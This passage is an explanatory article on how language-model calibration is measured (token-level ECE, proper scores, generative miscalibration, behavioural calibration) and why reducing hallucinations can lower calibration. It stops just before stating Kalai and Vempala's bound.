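# Calibration and hallucination in language models: what "less well-calibrated" means and why reducing false output can cost calibration

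## Background: predicting text, stating falsehoods and being calibrated

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns any passage a probability of appearing in writing. Developers of chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start by fitting such a distribution to an enormous collection of documents.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% probability, about 30% of them occur. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a link between the two in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Roughly, a model whose probabilities closely match its training text will produce falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, and methods that reduce those falsehoods tend to make the match less close. Yet many researchers, including Kalai and Vempala,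 also recommend a form of calibration as the cure for hallucination.

### One distribution, two uses

In practice a model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A next-token predictor gives a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, use a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is probably "blue", "green" or "clear", and probably not "refrigerator". Multiplying these next-token probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

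$$P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A distribution over whole documents and a next-token predictor are therefore the same object written in two ways, and training on whole documents amounts to the same objective as training on next tokens. Kalai and Vempala argue that the word-by-word format thus makes no statistical difference to hallucination, though it may matter once the limits of computation are considered. They are responding to a common explanation that blames the format, on the grounds that a model that has produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to finish the sentence somehow.

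A program can use the same distribution to predict text or to generate it. In prediction, the model ranks possible continuations of text that someone else supplies, as a phone keyboard does. In generation, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Predicting text well can mean being bad at generating true statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins "had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" because of glowing reviews. People do write sentences like that, so a good predictor should give high probability to both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna", and a keyboard that suggests both is working as intended. But when a generator makes up such a sentence, it combines a person, a dish, a restaurant and a day into a claim that is almost certainly false.

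An invented example shows how lopsided this is. The text mentions 1,000 people, 50 dishes, 200 restaurants and the seven days of last week, with the items in each group equally common. They combine into 70 million possible sentences. If everyone eats one lunch a day, 7,000 of those sentences are true, or one in 10,000. A model that has learned how often each name, dish and restaurant comes up, but has no information about who ate what, will predict lunch sentences about as well as is possible without that information, yet 9,999 in 10,000 of the lunch sentences it generates will be false.

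A perfect predictor would avoid this problem. It would give probability only to lunches that somebody really reports, so if all the reports were true, it would never generate a false one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), and add that such a predictor would need unlimited error-free text. Real training sets are finite and leave out most lunches, and no rule lets a model work out the missing ones from the rest.

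### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Developers measure prediction by cross-entropy, also called log loss. It is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the text that occurred, and lower is better. Writing $p$ for the distribution of real text and $\hat{p}$ for the model's,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

Perplexity is cross-entropy on another scale. With base-2 logs, it is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, which equals the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict.

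Suppose the Walden Pond sentence continues with "blue" half the time and with "green" and "clear" a quarter of the time each. Here are three models' scores on that one word:

| Model | blue | green | clear | Cross-entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.83 |
| Treats the words alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Leans hard on the favourite | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 3.54 |

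For the first row the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The third model gives the highest probability to the same word as the first, but it has the highest cross-entropy because half the time the text continues with a word to which it gave a probability of only 0.1. The first row's cross-entropy is the lowest possible because its probabilities equal the word frequencies in the text. Training that lowers cross-entropy therefore pushes the model towards those frequencies, whether or not Walden Pond is actually blue.

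### Base models, hallucination and abstention

Training on a large corpus with this objective is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the corpus does not label statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent writing to imitate. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through further training, using examples or rewards. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more probable. During post-training, matching the corpus is no longer the only aim, and often not the main one.

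Hallucinations persist after both stages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. They report this test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* article.

"Plausible" is essential to the definition. Misspellings and unmatched brackets are errors too, but they follow regular patterns that a model can learn, and large models rarely make them. The theory also concerns statements that are false about the world, not summaries that contradict the document they summarise. A checker could compare a summary with its source and filter out the mistakes, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must happen.

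Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". It can reduce the number of false statements without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. When it did answer, the newer model was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini.

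### The weather forecaster

The standard picture of calibration comes from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), in which the statistician A. P. Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day for a very long time. To test the forecaster, we take all the days with a forecast close to 30% and calculate the proportion that were wet. We do the same at 40%, 50% and so on, then plot the observed proportions against the forecasts. If the points fall on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated. The test compares forecasts only with outcomes, so nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain was on a particular day. Dawid cites work from 1977 in which experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

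Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, though. Dawid notes that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 turn out wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more informative. The second forecaster's cross-entropy is also lower, at 0.47 bits a day compared with 0.88 for the first.

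Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call the first type a climatological forecaster. The second type's forecasts are also sharper, meaning more concentrated. Gneiting et al. recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A forecaster can also be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose a third forecaster says rain is certain on the 50 days that looked wet to the second forecaster, and sunshine is certain on the other 150. The third forecaster is right on 180 of the 200 days, as often as the second forecaster's best guess, but is poorly calibrated because it rained on only 90% of the days when rain was called certain.

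To apply the test to a language model, we have to choose an event to take the place of rain. The event could be that a particular piece of text comes next. A model that gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.4 after "tuna" passes if writers continue that way 40% of the time. The event could also be that an answer is correct. A model that gives each answer in a batch 40% confidence passes if 40% of those answers are correct. The reference distribution is what the model's probabilities are compared with, which is a body of text in the first test and the truth of the answers in the second.

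### The claim and the opposite advice

Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because it applies only to models with good predictive calibration, which developers can give up. They say post-training does this, lowering hallucination rates "at the cost of reducing calibration as well". Two years later, in the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues came close to recommending it. They write that aligned models, meaning those that have been successfully post-trained, should not hallucinate and hence "should be poorly calibrated".

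Minimising cross-entropy makes a base model calibrated to its training text. A model calibrated in this way must make errors on facts it could not have learned, and the rate of these errors has a provable lower bound. A model that makes no such errors therefore cannot be calibrated in this way.

A model can't have a low hallucination rate on such facts without losing calibration, but losing calibration doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way were less calibrated and also hallucinated more, since differential privacy can push probability onto combinations that never appeared in the data.

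Much advice seems to contradict this. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want calibration to become a primary target of both training and evaluation, and treat hallucination as a common symptom of poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues take both positions in the 2025 version of their *Nature* article. They argue that a model free of errors must be uncalibrated, but also propose "behavioral calibration" as a goal, under which a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold and otherwise abstains.

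Vempala's short talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) covers the same material. He says that post-training reduces hallucination, as it should, and also reduces calibration, and he ends by recommending behavioural calibration. The written summary published with the talk muddles this by listing the destruction of calibration among the harms of post-training, whereas in the talk the loss comes along with the intended reduction in false statements.

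The contradiction disappears when we distinguish the two reference distributions, text and truth. Suppose a user asks an assistant what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, and it replies that it doesn't know. People who write about lunches almost never say that. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a model will seldom break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training documents never retract anything that way. The assistant's probabilities are therefore badly off when measured against text, but nothing is wrong with its reply when measured against truth, because it had no good grounds for any answer and gave none.

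By contrast, the base model spreads its probability over the dishes much as writers do, and it may even give each full sentence about the right chance of being true, one in 10,000 in the invented example. But the reader doesn't see that probability, only a flat statement that Alexa had the tuna. An assistant that abstains on questions like this one loses calibration in the 2024 sense, because its probabilities move away from the text, but it is behaviourally calibrated, because it holds back statements that are unlikely to be true.

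Writers who cite the theorem sometimes use a different sense of calibration from the theorem's. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites Kalai and Vempala for the view that hallucinations are a consequence of calibrated models, and in the next sentence defines a calibrated model as one whose confidence in a statement matches the probability that the statement is true. Hallucinations don't follow from calibration under that definition, because a calibrated model could abstain whenever its confidence was low.

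The usual illustration of calibration lost in post-training is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts and warn in the caption that they come from a multiple-choice test, and so do not show the kind of calibration that the theorem is about. The charts compare the model's probability for an option with how often that option was correct, while the theorem concerns how well the model's probabilities for text match how often that text occurs.

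## How calibration is measured in a language model

To interpret a calibration result, we need to know what event the model was predicting, what reference distribution the outcomes came from, and what the final number measures. These are obvious for a weather forecaster, but a language model gives probabilities to tokens, and through them to sentences, facts and answers, and researchers have defined calibration at each level.

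### Tokens: reliability diagrams and ECE

At the token level, the event being predicted is that a particular token comes next in a passage of real text. The simplest measurement uses only the token with the highest probability at each position. That probability is the model's confidence, and the prediction is correct if the writer used that token.

A reliability diagram plots these predictions the way Dawid plotted rain forecasts. We sort them into bins by confidence, then plot the fraction correct in each bin against its average confidence. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. It helps to show how many predictions each bin holds, because a point far from the diagonal matters little if it is based on only a few. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey histogram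 for this, and a black cross at the model's average confidence and accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. *FIRST* (2024), a paper on training smaller models to imitate larger ones, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and average confidence in bin $m$. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 tokens and we use three bins:

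| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 200 | 0.25 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 135 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.67 | 500 | 0.90 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, so confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

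The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If we put all 1,000 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.595, so the ECE drops to 0.055. It drops because the underconfidence at the bottom now cancels some of the overconfidence above it. Merging bins can never raise the ECE. Very narrow bins can inflate it. If every prediction had its own bin, a prediction made with 50% confidence would show a gap of 0.5 whether it was right or wrong, and a perfectly calibrated model would look badly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues use a variant called SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with smoothing.

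Scoring only the most probable token also leaves out most of the distribution, and a program that samples text from the model draws on all of it. Treating every token in the vocabulary as a separate forecast at every position would include the whole distribution, but *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) rejects this as incorrect and uninformative. It is uninformative because every model gets a very low average error. At each position the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token comes next, so the gaps between forecast and outcome can't add up to more than 2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average gap is then at most 0.00004.

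We could also calculate a separate ECE for each token in the vocabulary, but most tokens are too rare in any test set for this to work. *Full-ECE* (2024) instead measures token-level calibration in the full sense by pooling all the tokens and checking whether, among those given probability $q$, a fraction $q$ came next. The score still depends somewhat on the number of bins, with a relative standard deviation of about 8% for each of two models as that number varied. To avoid tiny averages, we can weight each token by the probability it received, which counts tokens about as often as the model would generate them.

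### Proper scores and their two parts

A low ECE doesn't show that a model's answers are better than chance. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that on yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, because it is right half the time.

The Brier score and log loss penalise this kind of forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Log loss is the cross-entropy that developers minimise in pretraining. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Some developers therefore use them as training rewards.

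Each score splits into a part for calibration and a part for what statisticians call refinement. Take all the occasions on which the forecast was $f$, and suppose the event happened on a fraction $o$ of them. The average squared error on those occasions is

$$o(1-f)^2 + (1-o)f^2 = (f-o)^2 + o(1-o)$$

The term $(f-o)^2$ measures miscalibration, and it disappears if the forecaster changes $f$ to $o$. The term $o(1-o)$ would remain even then. It is small when $o$ is close to 0 or 1, which happens when the forecaster is good at separating the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. If a forecaster uses several values $f_k$, each on a share $w_k$ of occasions, the two scores are

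$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, o_k(1-o_k)$$

$$\text{Log loss} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{KL}(o_k \,\|\, f_k) + \sum_k w_k\, H(o_k)$$

$H(o_k)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $o_k$, which is the lowest log loss possible without dividing the occasions into finer groups. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(o_k \,\|\, f_k)$, is the extra loss from forecasting $f_k$ when the frequency is $o_k$.

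The weather example from the previous section, with rain on 60 of 200 days, shows how the calibration and refinement parts of a score differ between forecasters. Three of the forecasters below divide the days into the same two groups, one of 50 days with rain on 45 and one of 150 days with rain on 15, but give the groups different probabilities. Each score is written as calibration part + refinement part = total.

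| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 | 0 + 0.88 = 0.88 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 | 0 + 0.47 = 0.47 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 0.17 + 0.47 = 0.64 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | infinite |

The forecaster who says 30% every day has nearly twice the log loss of the 90%-or-10% forecaster, but both are perfectly calibrated. The 70%-or-30% forecaster has a lower log loss than the one who always says 30%, but is worse calibrated. In the last row, the Brier score penalizes total certainty only slightly, but the log loss is infinite because it rained on 15 days when the forecaster had called rain impossible.

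The same thing happens with real models. Tian and colleagues tested Claude 1, an early Anthropic chat model, on trivia questions and measured its confidence both by repeated sampling and by asking it to state a probability. After a standard rescaling of the confidences, the stated probabilities had the lower ECE, 0.047 against 0.079, but the worse Brier score, 0.158 against 0.117. They were closer on average to the model's actual accuracy, but worse overall at predicting whether each answer was correct.

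We can't tell what happened to a language model's calibration from a change in its cross-entropy alone. A model that ignored context and assigned every word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the corpus would be calibrated to that corpus, but its cross-entropy would be very high.

### Why token-level calibration says little about facts

Before neural networks became standard, many systems used trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. A trigram model sets each word's probability to how frequently it followed that pair in the corpus. The model is therefore calibrated at the token level almost by construction, at least on text like its corpus. But trigram models mostly produced gibberish, as Kalai and Vempala observe, so they rarely hallucinated, because a hallucination has to be plausible.

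Kalai and colleagues use the example sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "out of" it cannot use the pronoun at the start. If the two sentences are equally common, and no others contain "out of", the model gives "her" and "his" 50% each. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but half of the completed sentences have the wrong pronoun.

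A modern model can process the whole sentence, but its calibration is still hard to measure because people can state one fact in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives the opening words "Paris", "It's" and "The" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These may match how often people begin their answers with each word, but none of them is the model's confidence that the capital is Paris. Every likely answer could name Paris, with only the phrasing uncertain. The model could also have perfectly calibrated probabilities for the opening words and then name the wrong city.

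Token-level calibration is relevant to factual accuracy when a single token is the whole answer, as in true-or-false and multiple-choice tests. The probability of the next token is then also the probability of an answer. *FIRST* restricts the model to one token from a set such as A, B, C and D, and checks the chosen letter against the answer key. The calibration charts for GPT-4 also show calibration on single-token answers.

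### Generative miscalibration

Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem of wording by defining calibration over statements instead of tokens. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document from the training distribution states $y$, in any wording, and let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates a document stating $y$. This definition still compares the model with what people write, and it involves truth only because the theory assumes that the training documents contain no errors.

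The calculation has three steps:

- Group the statements by the probability the model gives them, so that everything with $g(y) = z$ is in one group.
- Within each group $B$, replace every $p(y)$ with the group average, $\bar{p}(y) = p(B)/|B|$.
- Take the total variation distance between these averaged probabilities and the model's own, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

Written out, the miscalibration is

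$$\text{Mis}_\infty(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\bigl|\bar{p}(y) - g(y)\bigr|$$

Since the model gives every statement in a group the same probability, we get the same number by taking the absolute difference between each group's total probability under the text and under the model, then halving the sum of these differences. The result runs from 0 to 1. The infinity sign means the number of groups is unlimited. A model scores 0 if the statements it generates with probability $z$ also have probability $z$, on average, in the training distribution.

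Suppose there are six statements about lunch, A to F. People write only the true ones, A to D. E and F are plausible but false.

| Statement | Training distribution | Model | Model after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The original model is perfectly calibrated, even though 20% of what it generates is false. The two statements it assigns a probability of 0.3 (A and B) have an average probability of 0.3 in the training distribution, and the four it assigns 0.1 (C, D, E and F) have an average of 0.1. If a developer moves the probability of E and F onto A and B, the model stops generating falsehoods, but its miscalibration rises from 0 to 0.2. It now assigns A and B a total of 0.8, compared with 0.6 in the training distribution, and C and D a total of 0.2, compared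 with 0.4. Moving the probability onto C and D instead would keep the model calibrated, but the developer would have to know that C and D are true and that E and F are false.

A useless model can pass this test too, much like the forecaster who always says 30%. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that if a model generates every statement with equal probability, all the statements are in one group, and that group's average matches automatically.

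Grouping statements by exact probability is impractical when there are many of them, because hardly any two have the same probability. Kalai and Vempala's main definition therefore uses adaptive bins, each covering about the same share of the model's output. An alternative uses bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale. If this alternative compares only each bin's total probability under the model and the text, a single bin always gives zero error, because both totals are 1. The main definition, by contrast, compares the averaged text probabilities with the model's probability for each statement, so a single bin gives zero error only if the model spreads its probability evenly.

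Generative miscalibration is hard to calculate for a real chatbot because it requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of every statement and knowing how often people make each statement. Kalai and Vempala suggest testing the theory on artificial data in which each fact has only one wording.

Generative miscalibration can also change greatly when cross-entropy barely changes. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log loss is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is very little for a long document. But if almost every real document states some fact, the program's miscalibration is about 0.99, close to the maximum.

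### The single-threshold gap

In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Kalai and colleagues use a weaker measure, written $\delta$. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of errors. The measure uses a single threshold, $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

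where $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is the training distribution. With questions about birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the threshold is 1/364. An auditor could sample answers from the model and from the training data and count how many of each the model rates above 1/364. If 90% of the model's own answers are above the threshold but only 70% of the answers in the data are, $\delta$ is 0.2.

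Kalai and colleagues show how weak this test is by comparing it with ways of testing a weather forecaster. A very lenient test checks only whether the forecaster's average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. A stricter one checks whether the two match on days when the forecast was above some level, and $\delta$ is a test of that kind. Dawid's test requires a match at every level. A model can therefore have $\delta = 0$ and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose writers choose one statement 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, while the model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. If both statements are above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero but $\text{Mis}_\infty$ is 0.2. But $\delta$ can never be larger than $\text{Mis}_\infty$ when the two are calculated over the same set of statements, since $T$ is made up of whole groups.

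This weakness is useful, because it makes it easier to argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of everything in $T$ by a factor $s$ and then rescale so that the total is 1 again. The cross-entropy becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) - p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat{p}(T) + 1 - \hat{p}(T)\bigr)$$

With natural logs, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and has been trained until small changes no longer help, its $\delta$ should be close to zero. The argument covers only training on cross-entropy, so it doesn't show that $\delta$ stays close to zero after post-training.

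### Confidence in answers

For answer-level calibration, the event is that an answer is correct, and the reference distribution comes from an answer key. Among answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. ECE, the Brier score and log loss all apply directly once each answer has a confidence. Getting that confidence is the hard part, and *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu et al., 2024) compares many ways to do it.

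Some methods calculate confidence from token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as answers get longer. Inverse perplexity corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.32 and their geometric mean is 0.75. The geometric mean still partly measures wording, so a correct answer phrased unusually gets a low score. Another method, called P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of the next tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

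Other methods sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. If seven of ten responses give Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy across a set of questions. They use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer. Their general definition works with any way of grouping responses, so a model can be calibrated under one grouping and not under another.

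Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for how a model trained only to match text can have confidence that matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. If the text that follows such questions usually gives the right answer, the model could lower its cross-entropy by moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions. Pretraining should find simple improvements like this one. But the model produces its response one token at a time, so it can make the correction only if it can predict, before it begins, roughly how likely it is to end up at each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect semantic calibration in base models that answer directly, but not necessarily in models that reason step by step first or in post-trained models.

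The third approach is to prompt the model for its confidence, either as a probability or as a phrase such as "almost certain", along with its answer or afterwards. Tian and colleagues converted such phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people. This approach works with any chatbot, even if its developer hides the token probabilities, but Valentin and colleagues warn that some commercial models may decline to answer instead of reporting a low number.

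The choice of method can affect measured calibration as much as the choice of model. On a set of science questions, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model behind ChatGPT, had an ECE of 0.256 with repeated sampling and 0.312 with a sampled version of P(True), but 0.065 when it listed four guesses and stated a probability for each. An ECE therefore means little unless the method is reported with it. Grading can also add errors, since Tian and colleagues had to use GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge whether a response meant the same as the reference answer.

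Answer-level ECE can also change when only accuracy changes. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question and gets 80% right, so its ECE is zero. On a harder set of questions it still reports 80% but gets only 60% right, so its ECE rises to 0.2. An overconfident model can also improve its ECE by learning more facts. If it always reports 90% and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.2 to zero, even though it is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. A comparison of two models should therefore give accuracy and average confidence as well as ECE.

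Pooling questions can also hide calibration errors. Suppose the model that always reports 80% gets 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions right, with equal numbers of each. Its overall ECE is zero, but its confidence is 15 points off in each subject. To address this, Valentin and colleagues adjust their scores with multicalibration, which aims for calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs.

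### Behavioural calibration

The behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues propose needs no confidence number. The instructions state the threshold $t$, and the scoring makes it best to answer only above it. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $c$ of being right can expect

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, and this is positive exactly when $c > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (One sentence in the 2025 paper has the rule backwards, with the model abstaining when its chance of being right is above the target.)

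An auditor runs the same questions at several confidence thresholds and compares the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a model is right on only 70% of the questions it answers at a threshold of 0.9, it is answering too often. The auditor also has to consider how many questions the model answers, because a model that abstains on everything makes no mistakes. A sharper check is to measure accuracy on the questions that the model answers at 0.75 but declines at 0.9, which should be between 75% and 90%. With enough thresholds, this method amounts to a reliability diagram based on when the model answers or abstains instead of on the confidence it reports. The method also avoids the problem of wording, since the auditor only has to decide whether each response is right, wrong or an abstention.

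### What "less well-calibrated" asserts

Kalai and Vempala's claim about post-training concerns generative calibration. They mean that a post-trained model makes statements in different proportions from the training text. The GPT-4 charts show answer-level calibration. A model can get worse on one kind of calibration while getting better on the other.

Calibration has other meanings too. For example, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the randomness of a model's output with its log loss on human text. None of these measures is a rate of false statements, so "less well-calibrated" does not by itself mean "hallucinates more".

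| Measure | Event predicted | Reference distribution | Resulting number | What "less well-calibrated" asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level ECE, favourite token | The model's favourite token comes next | Real text | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | The favourite comes next more or less often than its probability implies |
| Token-level ECE, whole vocabulary | Any given token comes next | Real text | Average gap over all tokens | Tokens given probability $q$ don't come next a fraction $q$ of the time |
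| Brier score or log loss | A token comes next, or an answer is correct | Real text or an answer key | Average penalty, lower is better | Nothing from the total alone; the calibration part has to be larger |
| Generative miscalibration | A document makes a given statement | Training distribution | Distance from 0 to 1 | The model makes groups of statements more or less often than writers do |
| Single-threshold gap $\delta$ | A text is one that the model rates above $1/\lvert\mathcal{E}\rvert$ | Training distribution | Difference between two shares, from 0 to 1 | The model produces such texts more or less often than they occur in the data |
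| Answer-level ECE | An answer is correct | Answer key | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Confidence is further from accuracy, whichever of the two moved |
| Behavioural calibration | An answer is correct, at a stated threshold | Answer key | Rates of right answers, errors and abstentions at each threshold | The model answers when it should abstain, or abstains when it should answer |

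## Why a calibrated predictor produces false statements about rare facts

People keep writing things that nobody has written before. A model whose probabilities match what people write must therefore give some probability to statements that aren't in its training data. If most of those statements are false and the model can't tell which are true, most of the ones it produces will be false. To calculate the rate of these false statements, we need to estimate how often the next document would state something new.

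### Estimating what the training data leaves out

Alan Turing devised such an estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus consists of 20 lunch reports. Four lunches appear six, four, three and two times, and five others appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report will describe a new lunch is the fraction of reports whose lunch appears exactly once, here 5/20, or 25%.

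This works because we can treat each report as if it had just arrived and compare it with the other 19. Its lunch is missing from those 19 only if it appeared exactly once in the original 20. Repeating this for every report gives five new lunches in 20 tries. Each try uses 19 reports for comparison instead of 20, so the estimate is slightly high on average, by at most $1/n$ for $n$ reports.

Statisticians call the probability that the next item is new the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the gap between the estimate and the missing mass is at most

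$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{n}}$$

For 20 reports this margin is greater than 1, so the guarantee is useless. For a million reports, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points with 99% probability.

When the items are facts, Kalai and Vempala call the estimate the monofact rate. They give reasons to doubt that even a corpus covering most of the web states nearly every fact more than once. Developers work to remove duplicates, and in many kinds of data a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. The notes of a public meeting, for example, can easily contain details found in no other document.

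### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a large set of plausible statements of one kind, such as who ate what and where. Some are facts and the rest are falsehoods. The model produces text without a prompt, and its training set consists of $n$ independent draws from an unchanging distribution of documents. They also assume the following:

- The facts are arbitrary, so nobody can work out the missing ones from the rest.
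- The training data contains no errors, and each document states at most one fact.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts. If $F$ is the set of facts and $H$ the set of falsehoods, then $|F| \le e^{-s}|H|$ for some large $s$.
- No unseen statement is especially likely. Given the training data, all unseen statements have the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency in future text.

A publication date is an arbitrary fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, doesn't follow from any rule, so a model has to learn it through repetition. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 even if nobody has ever written that down.

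Let $g(H)$ be the model's hallucination rate, meaning the total probability that it gives to falsehoods, and let $\widehat{MF}$ be the monofact rate. Under these assumptions, any training method produces a model that satisfies

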